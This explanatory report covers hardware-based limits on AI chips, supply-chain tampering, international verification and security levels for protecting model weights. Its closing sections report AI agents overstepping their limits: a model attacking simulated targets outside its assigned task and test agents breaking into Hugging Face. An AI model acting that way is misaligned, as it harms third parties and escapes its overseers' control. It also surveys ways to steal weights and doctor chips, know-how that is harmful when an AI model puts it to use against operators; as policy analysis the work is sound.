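Aarne, Fist and Withers, who wrote the CNAS report, estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Ansari uses their estimate. Baker and colleagues explain that companies may be slow to start because better security on the AI chip itself can delay or change the whole product, and companies are under commercial pressure to move quickly.

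The four years look plausible if AI computing keeps growing. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of all NVIDIA chips in use doubles every 10 months. At that rate, the total would be about 28 times larger after four years. If every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would then supply less than 4 percent of the total. If sales slowed, the change would take longer.

Even a small share of old chips could matter, however, because a developer that kept 16,000 unmodified ones could still cross the EU's threshold in 18 days. A firmware update is therefore an attractive stopgap. Governments could require it by law, or it could be a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. But owners who planned to break the rules would have good reason to refuse.

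### Stolen keys, faults and costs

Expiring licences depend heavily on the authority's private key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and the limits would stop working. If every copy of the key were destroyed, no chip could renew its licence, and each would stop once its allowance ran out.

Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from one theft, and keeping backups in several places to guard against destruction. Each licence could also require signatures from several organisations, though governments would have to agree on which ones. Licences that lasted several days would leave time to restore a failed connection to the authority or to carry the messages by hand. Longer licences are safer for honest owners but also give a thief more time.

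A fault in the licensing circuits could shut down a chip that should keep running. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk with the methods they use for a chip's other components. But the number of blocks makes this harder. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly shutting down during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would suffer such a fault. Manufacturers would need extremely reliable blocks, or chips that could work around a faulty one.

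Even if everything worked, owners would have to request and install licences, and in the firmware design they would lose any unused allowance when a chip powered off. Petrie expects companies to automate most of this, and thinks they would prefer it to giving a regulator remote access to their machines.

Renewing licences also means sending data out of secure data centres. Petrie estimates that a chip's random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. For 16,000 chips, that would be 2.6 gigabytes at every renewal. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so the operator would need to make sure nobody was using them to smuggle out secrets.

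In return, owners might be able to buy chips they otherwise couldn't. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might place fewer export controls on chips whose use they could reliably limit. They add that governments might need to be extremely confident before removing existing controls, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding new ones.

Supporters of compute governance are cautious about these mechanisms too. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement by hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari notes. The description still fits, given the lack of prototypes.

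### NVIDIA's objections and Foster's bill

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that the company's GPUs should never contain off-switches. He pointed out that hospitals use the chips in scanners and that air-traffic radar systems depend on them. He wrote that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", in a passage quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that NVIDIA prefers software features that users control.

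Reber was writing about controls that can disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. With an expiring licence, the owner knows about the control, and there is no off command for a hacker to send. CNAS would also use licences mainly on the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover, which should leave out most scanners and radar systems. But a hacker who blocked renewals for long enough could still shut down a data centre, so these differences don't remove NVIDIA's concern. The company also has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions that might put off buyers.

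Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, wants to make licences mandatory. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing American regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for stopping chips without a proper export licence from starting up.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would deal only with the first part. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted in August 2025 that the bill left room for later measures, including remote off-switches. The bill's current version could reveal that a chip had been diverted but not disable the chip, according to Infobae, which relayed reporting by MIT Technology Review in November 2026. NVIDIA's new requirement that some overseas cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence has the same limit.

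In early December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the act's inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. That check alone would not stop a chip whose licence expired while it was running, so the chip would also need a meter or a clock that forced it to check again. If Congress applied the rule to chips already in use, enforcement would probably have to rely on firmware, which has the weaknesses Petrie describes. Chips with thousands of security blocks would take years to arrive, even if manufacturers began designing them now.

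## How could rival states rely on the same device?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, and each let the other install meters in its data centres. A Chinese developer would worry that the American meter was copying its most secret work. American inspectors would worry that the developer had altered the meter to report false totals. The two governments could buy the meters from a company in a third country, but then both would have to trust that company and its suppliers.

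If rival states cannot rely on the same device, they may not reach an agreement at all. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the prospects for agreements on AI may depend on whether states can verify them.

The problem grows when the shared device is a whole computer. Re-running a developer's jobs takes AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart point out that both states would need confidence in everyone who helped make them, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Intel and the memory maker Micron.

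### How someone could doctor a chip

Few companies make a chip alone. In *Integrity at Every Link*, Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers write that the owners of chip designs rely on outside firms to cut costs and stay competitive. One firm may supply ready-made blocks of circuitry, and another may turn the design into a physical layout. A foundry then prints the layout on silicon, and a packaging plant assembles the finished part. A dishonest firm at any of these stages could add or alter circuits, a change that engineers call a **hardware Trojan**.

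A Trojan added during design could hide in a circuit block bought from another company. Factory tests mostly confirm that a chip does what its designers intended, and rarely check for anything extra. If the Trojan stayed dormant until it received one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could need up to 585 years to trigger it.

A foundry could change a chip's doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This can make a transistor behave differently without changing its shape, so an ordinary image of the circuit would still match the design.

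Packaging creates another opportunity for tampering. An AI chip usually combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, such as a processor and stacks of memory. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* explains that the dies may come from different factories and countries, and that someone could substitute a doctored one. Verifying the package's identity doesn't verify each die inside.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, adds that the main danger changes over a chip's life. Trojans are mostly a risk in early design and manufacture, while side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as power consumption, are more common once a chip is in use. Rival states have to worry about both, because the party under suspicion may hold the device for years.

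*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats to chips from design to manufacture and the available countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who rely on the survey, note that an update cannot repair a malicious block, altered doping or a substituted die once the chip is in use.

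Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also suggest that neutral bodies carry out the checks, and that manufacturers share data in ways that protect their trade secrets. This is a reason to have a small, simple chip do the metering and signing, since it would be much easier to examine thoroughly than a GPU with 80 billion transistors.

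### Publishing the design

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware at start-up. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) recommended that AI chip makers use open-source designs for it, so that a state could examine the part it most needed to trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes making the whole guarantee processor open source.

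An open design lets outsiders look for faults without the maker's permission. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, did this with NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They used language models to plan an attack on one module and ran it in simulation. Of 31 requests, 30 reached other parts of the accelerator without the module checking whether the sender had permission. The surrounding chip may block such requests first, so this doesn't show that any product is vulnerable. Hasan and colleagues also warn that the models' findings need to be confirmed by simulation or formal proof.

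Scher and Thiergart note that open processors are far slower than leading AI chips, so they could guard or meter a GPU but could not replace the GPUs in a shared verification centre. Building trust in such a centre might take years of joint work.

### Opening a random sample

Inspectors can take some chips apart to find out what a factory made. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that an international body oversee the production of guarantee processors, partly by camera. Every processor would undergo automated tests at a laboratory chosen at random, so that nobody could arrange for a biased one. The body would then examine a small random sample more closely, using detailed imaging on some of it.

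In the paper's example, an attacker who doctors 1,000 processors has a 63 percent chance of being caught, which corresponds to sampling one processor in a thousand. At that rate, an attacker who doctored only ten would have a 1 percent chance of being caught. Sampling therefore works better against false reports than against spying. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would need thousands of doctored devices, whereas a spy might need only one in the right building.

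A different use of chance can protect against the spy. Suppose an inspector brings 100 supposedly identical meters, and the operator picks one at random to install and takes the other 99 apart. If the inspector has doctored one meter, the operator has only a 1 percent chance of installing it and will otherwise take it apart. If the inspector later wants to check the installed meter for tampering, the two sides would have to examine it together on site, because by then it could contain secrets.

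All this assumes that the examiners would recognise a doctored chip, which is doubtful when the tampering changes the chip's doping. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a forum run by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, suggests testing the examiners by secretly mixing altered chips into the batch. The organisers would commit to a list of these chips in advance, so that they could later prove which ones they had altered.

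The discussion also raises two unsolved problems. A half-destroyed chip can no longer sign anything, so it may be hard to show which chip the examiners took apart. A dishonest examiner could also claim to have found a Trojan in a sound chip, and nobody could check the claim if the examination had destroyed the evidence.

### Sealing the device

A casing is meant to protect the device against an owner who opens it later, which sampling at the factory cannot do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes casings that show traces of an intrusion, casings that disable the chip, and casings that derive a secret key from their own physical properties, so that damage to the casing destroys the key.

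*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains how this kind of casing developed. Older casings contain a mesh of fine wires and a circuit that needs constant power to keep measuring the mesh's resistance, which reveals a cut or a drill hole. Newer designs measure how much electric charge different parts of the mesh can store. These values vary slightly between casings because of manufacturing differences, so they serve as a kind of fingerprint, called a physical unclonable function (PUF). At start-up, the device computes a key from the measurements and uses it to decrypt its other secrets. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements are different, the key is wrong and the secrets stay encrypted. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a way to protect a switched-off device without a battery.

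The mesh's sensitivity is hard to set. A mesh that ignores ordinary changes in its surroundings may also miss a very small hole, while a stricter one may destroy an honest owner's keys. AI chips make this harder. Reuel and colleagues point out that these chips need powerful cooling and very fast links to other chips, both of which have to pass through the casing.

Radio waves could protect a whole computer. An antenna inside the case sends out a signal, and another measures the echoes, which change if someone inserts a probe. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker could build a replica of the computer and practise on it. It proposes adding a surface whose reflections the system can change.

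Happel works on casings specifically for AI hardware at the company TamperSec, whose 2026 proposal Cankaya and colleagues cite. According to a recruitment notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. This is the company's own claim, and a buyer would want to see outsiders try to defeat the product.

A sealed box can also make the other side more suspicious. If the inspector supplies it, the operator cannot look inside without breaking the seal, so the two sides would have to examine the contents together before sealing it.

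### Trusting only one's own parts

The gateway for recording a data centre's traffic avoids much of this problem because each side relies only on its own processors. Hashing is easy to duplicate, so each side can hash the same traffic, and a doctored processor on one side would produce a visible mismatch.

MIRI takes a similar approach in its plan for verification with little trust. The system would use ordinary components, fit existing AI hardware and prevent confidential data, even when encrypted, from leaving the monitored building. The plan requires strong physical security, including guards and controlled access.

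The method suits devices outside the chip. It doesn't suit a licence check built into a GPU, because neither government can run its own copy of that circuit alongside and compare the two.

### Signatures from several governments

Shared control can at least stop any one government from controlling such a chip alone. Ansari describes proposals in which a large training run could start only after all the parties had signed their approval. He compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In another version, each chip would need an operating licence signed by every government in a group, or by a majority of them. The chip would store each government's public key and count the valid signatures before it ran. The same check could apply to firmware updates, so that no single government could use one to install a back door.

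Requiring fewer signatures makes renewals more reliable but lets a smaller group control approvals. Suppose five governments each have an independent 1 percent chance of missing a renewal deadline. If all five must sign, about 5 percent of renewals will fail. If any three are enough, only about one in 100,000 will fail, but three governments could then approve each other's training runs and refuse everyone else's.

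Nobody has built a prototype system for approving training runs. Its designers would still have to decide who signs, how each government protects its key, what happens when a government doesn't respond, and how much delay developers can accept. Signatures also can't protect a chip if its maker has built in a way around the check.

### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking states that may want to deceive it. It keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, watches them by camera, and analyses satellite images and environmental samples. Inspectors also close containers with seals that are hard to copy and return later to see whether the seals are intact, so they don't have to trust the owner between visits.

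An **information barrier** addresses a problem closer to the one in AI. To confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, an inspector wants to measure its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. The barrier encloses the detector and its computer in a shielded box that shows only a green or red light. The owner checks beforehand that nothing except the light can get out, and the inspector checks that the light depends on the measurement. The closed facility for re-running AI jobs would likewise send out only a pass or a fail.

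Harack and colleagues, in a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, find that several possible AI agreements resemble past agreements on sensitive information and dual-use goods. They expect the AI agreements to be roughly as verifiable as those were, with secrecy as the main limit. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares chips favourably with nuclear dual-use goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Belfield would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI, which would give them a reason to admit inspectors.

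The comparison fails in other places:

- An information barrier can use simple electronics because it answers one narrow question. Re-running an AI job takes chips as complex as those under inspection.
- A country can design its own radiation detector. Few can make an advanced AI chip, so a concentrated supply chain may leave one side dependent on the other's companies.
- Nuclear material has to leave its container before anyone can misuse it, and a seal will show this. An operator can misuse a chip by loading different software and never touch the casing. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that software is easier to change or hide than hardware.
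- Computing power has far more civilian uses than fissile material, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, so inspectors have much more legitimate activity to examine.
- The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign government could disable.

### Why visible traces may be enough

Ansari considers tamper-evidence a sufficient standard against states. Inspectors could find traces of tampering on the casing, cut a suspect chip open, or notice that a chip's identity no longer matches the registry.

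This standard fits large training runs because they take time. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example need 65 days to train the model, so inspectors who visited every month could find broken casings before the run ended. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends tamper-evident casings where inspectors have access and misuse does not have to be prevented immediately. Where a chip could do serious harm within days, a casing that disabled it after tampering would be safer.

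Tamper-evidence protects the inspecting side better than the inspected one. A false report can still lead to sanctions after inspectors discover it, but nobody can take back a stolen model. A developer therefore needs leaks to be impossible, or at least very small, so proposals such as MIRI's keep confidential data in the building. An intact casing also doesn't rule out a Trojan that was inside the device from the start.

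*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) shows how far current practice is from this kind of inspection. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies, and auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, using ordinary software access and limited private information. AAL-2 takes months and adds deeper access, internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring.

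AAL-4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confirmation even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors, who would need a full understanding of its systems, hardware and management. According to Ansari, the level includes continuous monitoring, inspections at short notice, signed reports from hardware and the destruction of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Among the technical obstacles, researchers have extracted signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000, and no survey has found a reliable test for doctored chips. Organisationally, someone would have to create an auditor with the staff and the legal right to inspect a company's data centres at short notice and destroy some of its chips.

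### The dispute over back doors in NVIDIA's chips

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said it acted because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and because American AI experts had reportedly said that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also said it was protecting Chinese users' data. The regulator asked NVIDIA for documents, but its statement did not identify any back door that had been found.

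NVIDIA denied the accusation, according to TRT World. The company has also argued against off-switches in general, saying hackers could use them. But outsiders can't easily check a denial about a chip with a closed design.

The lawmakers want tracking because chips are getting past their export controls, and the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement had support from both parties, as Thubron notes in *China summons Nvidia over potential security concerns in H20 chips*. More evidence of smuggling appeared in 2026, when the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 banned chips in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. NVIDIA replied that diversion was insignificant, at less than half a percent in recent court cases.

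Lava found the chips through NVIDIA's monitoring software, which data centres install to check the health of their servers. People outside the network can often reach this software, sometimes without a password. Lava didn't need a back door, but the episode gives Chinese officials a reason to worry about ordinary monitoring tools as well as hidden ones.

Security may not be Beijing's only motive. In January 2026, China restricted imports of NVIDIA's more powerful H200 to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts variously suspected security concerns, support for Chinese chip makers and trade bargaining. Late in the year, NVIDIA was still selling few H200s in China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted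 firms* (2026).

Parts of China's defence sector seem less worried. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that since 2022 at least 23 of NVIDIA's listed Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations the United States had blacklisted for military ties. Some tenders specified NVIDIA chips or equivalents. The records don't show what the suppliers delivered, and the buyers may have planned to use the chips on isolated networks, where a back door would have trouble sending anything out.

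## What does it take to secure a data centre that holds frontier models?

Limits on training runs are much less effective if a thief can copy the finished weights. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate over 15 trillion tokens for $78 million.

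Weak security also undermines verification. An intruder who can alter a data centre's logs, training records or monitoring devices can make an honest developer look guilty or a dishonest one look innocent.

Earlier sections usually treated the data centre's owner as the suspect, but here the owner is the victim and wants the defences to work. Most later discussion of those defences builds on the RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They concentrated on weights because weights combine everything the developer spent on compute, data and research, and because they form a very large file that few people need to read directly. Thieves have already obtained such files. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and counts at least one of them among the most capable models of its time.

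### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into categories by the resources they can spend on one operation. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level should withstand attackers in that category.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting advantage | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
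| Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an employee's access | SL3 |
| Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | SL5 |

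The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer therefore has to judge whether its model is valuable enough to be the target of a top-priority operation.

RAND then lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Experts scored each one's chance of success from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (over 80 percent), assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. The table has one example from each group.

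| Group | Example | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | State | Top-priority state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing logins | Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking access controls | Exploiting a flaw in their code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Avoiding access controls | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
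| AI-specific attacks | Working out a model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Entering an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

"Success" here means that the attack helps the thief get closer to the weights, though the thief may still need other attacks to finish the theft. However, each score covers a single operation. If ten operations each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

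The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states. RAND suspects that its scores for states are too low, because victims often take years to discover their attacks and governments rarely publish what they know. The table also shows why a company can't make up for one weakness, such as an administrator who can be bribed, by spending more on another defence, such as software security.

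### What each level adds

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Separate machines for weights, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, insider-threat programme | 2 |
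| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, strict control of software | 4 |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information | 8 |

Independent layers of security are valuable because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, two would let through 25 percent, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. In practice the layers are never fully independent, since one administrator may have the passwords for several.

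In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's benchmarks are a rough average of these views, and nobody has tested them by attacking a complete system built to each level.

### Designing for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level into a draft standard. They published it in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The first version covers only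 measures that take years to prepare.

Its central idea is to keep the weights in as few places as possible. The developer's SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas that hold the machines with direct access to protected models. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only tested and signed code can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. A hacker on the internet therefore has no direct route in, and malicious software that gets into the wider network still can't run on the enclave's machines. The last barrier is a physical limit on outgoing data.

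Reducing the number of people with access to the weights protects against insiders. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number was in the low tens, but others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unrealistic. The compromise is to let more people use the model through software that returns answers but doesn't let them copy the weights.

Sensitive operations also need two people's approval, and at least two authorised people must always be present in the secure area. This stops a lone spy or disgruntled employee, but not two people working together. If two of 50 authorised people were spies and the company paired staff at random, one pairing in 1,225 would put them together. At 20 pairings a day, that would happen about every two months, so companies also need to choose staff carefully and monitor them.

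Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher grade. Vetting for the top grades includes verified interviews with candidates and their references. Only staff in the highest grade may enter the secure area without an escort.

The buildings follow American standards for rooms that hold classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, entrances have two interlocking doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee, and wireless devices are forbidden. These measures stop intruders and hidden transmitters. Shielding and filtered power protect against spies outside who measure electromagnetic signals or power use to learn what the machines are doing.

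RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights while chips process them. It suits this purpose better than it suits verification, because an owner who wants to protect a model has no reason to attack their own chips. It is still insufficient for SL5 because it is weak against physical attacks and depends on the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can keep their memory private even when the rest of the server is compromised, and they warn developers to approach chip makers early because such features take years to build.

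The draft standard's supply-chain rules require approved suppliers, inspections for tampering and tests for counterfeit parts, because equipment can arrive already compromised. Data sent between secure sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one does not expose it. Training data needs checking too, since an attacker can plant text that makes a model misbehave later. The developer would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that no current method reliably detects such attacks by a sophisticated adversary.

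### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A thief who can steal the method used to train a model may not need its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scheme to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It lists 44 ways to steal these techniques and draws on consultations with 20 experts.

A thief who steals algorithmic improvements needs less compute to train a language model. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. With two years' worth of improvements, a thief would need only an eighth as much, so 2,000 chips could do the work of 16,000. The thief would still need data and skilled engineers.

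A company can lock away model weights because they are a file, but a valuable technique may be short enough to explain in conversation or read from someone's screen. The experts in the 2026 study worried most about bribed employees, former staff, and researchers who say too much at conferences. An internal AI assistant that can search all of a company's code can also reveal a project's secrets to employees who don't work on it. The main remedy is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know everything about a valuable method.

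### What security costs

Research slows down when engineers can't run new code on the model until someone has tested and signed it. Dividing information into compartments also makes it harder for researchers to learn from each other. The two highest levels for protecting algorithmic insights could involve limits on researchers' travel and communication, which might drive some of them to competitors with fewer rules. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the measures likely to harm productivity and company culture, and it did not estimate the size of that harm.

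Isolation also conflicts with training a model across several sites. Under the draft standard, any large transfer between weight enclaves has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites training a model by reinforcement learning might exchange their results once a day. A 65-day run would then allow 65 exchanges, whereas ordinary training exchanges data at every step. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the disk requirement may make training across distant sites impossible.

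An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet either. RAND therefore made an exception for models in public use, and recommended developing special hardware to protect them. The Task Force avoids the problem by designing mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. This design may suit a company's most advanced model for a while, but a copy released to customers would have weaker protection.

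Developers have to make some security decisions before they have a model worth stealing. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate and that foreign states may want to sabotage them as well as steal from them. Shielding and secure rooms are much easier to include in a new building than to add to one full of working machines.

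### How much government help does SL5 need?

RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. One reason is that a private company screening its staff for spies can check references but cannot search classified records. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government security clearance, but leave open whether it would be good enough. If it isn't, they suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

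Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that states pose threats no laboratory can deal with alone. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible actions. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

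The government could also do some of the work itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort covering hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. IFP, the think tank that published his essay, notes that a leading laboratory's software can contain billions of lines of code, far more than its staff could check by hand. Nevo wants the NSA and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, to help develop and share better ways of auditing such code.

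This case for government help is strong against top-priority state operations but much weaker for SL1 to SL3, which companies can achieve with their own staff and commercial tools. RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that security is considerably harder for companies whose own government is willing to use its powers against them.

American standards are still at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. Guo and Tomlinson published it in July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI data centres.

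Standards alone may change little. RAND studied how governments made companies follow security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It concluded that a working system also needs capable institutions, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The NIST and SL5 drafts propose requirements, but they don't establish an inspector or set penalties.

### Where the laboratories stand

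There is little public evidence about how secure the laboratories are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the lower-level measures, which largely match good industry practice. Gekker and colleagues, however, write that neither laboratories, other companies nor governments have adopted systematic practices for AI security. Neither study included audits of particular laboratories, so it is hard to say whether any has reached SL3. The Task Force's target date suggests that SL5 is at least two years away.

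Voluntary commitments don't guarantee adequate security. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A company can therefore publish a demanding security plan and keep developing models even if it falls behind on that plan.

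### AI as the attacker

RAND measures an attacker by the number of experts it can employ, but AI can now do some of their work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model from Anthropic. In one test, The Last Ones, taking over a corporate network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

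| Model and date | Complete takeovers in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 |

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in more than a third of such comparisons. But AISI also reported that the newer version completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before. The evidence that AI can carry out a long attack by itself is therefore stronger than the evidence of how fast it improved in one month.

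The ranges were easier to break into than a well-defended data centre. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that they had no active defenders or security monitoring, so nobody would notice an intruder and respond. The results are weak evidence of whether a model could get into an SL4 or SL5 network.

They matter more for the lower levels. A hundred successful runs would represent about 2,000 hours of expert work, roughly a year for one person. An attacker with a small budget might therefore attempt operations that RAND would have expected only from a larger team. The attacker would still need access to a capable model, and the legitimate versions usually have safeguards against misuse. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's restrictions, which could make it easier to attack another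 laboratory.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, about seven months earlier. AISI has since published results on Astra. According to The Next Web, an early version tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

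### When a laboratory's own models attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

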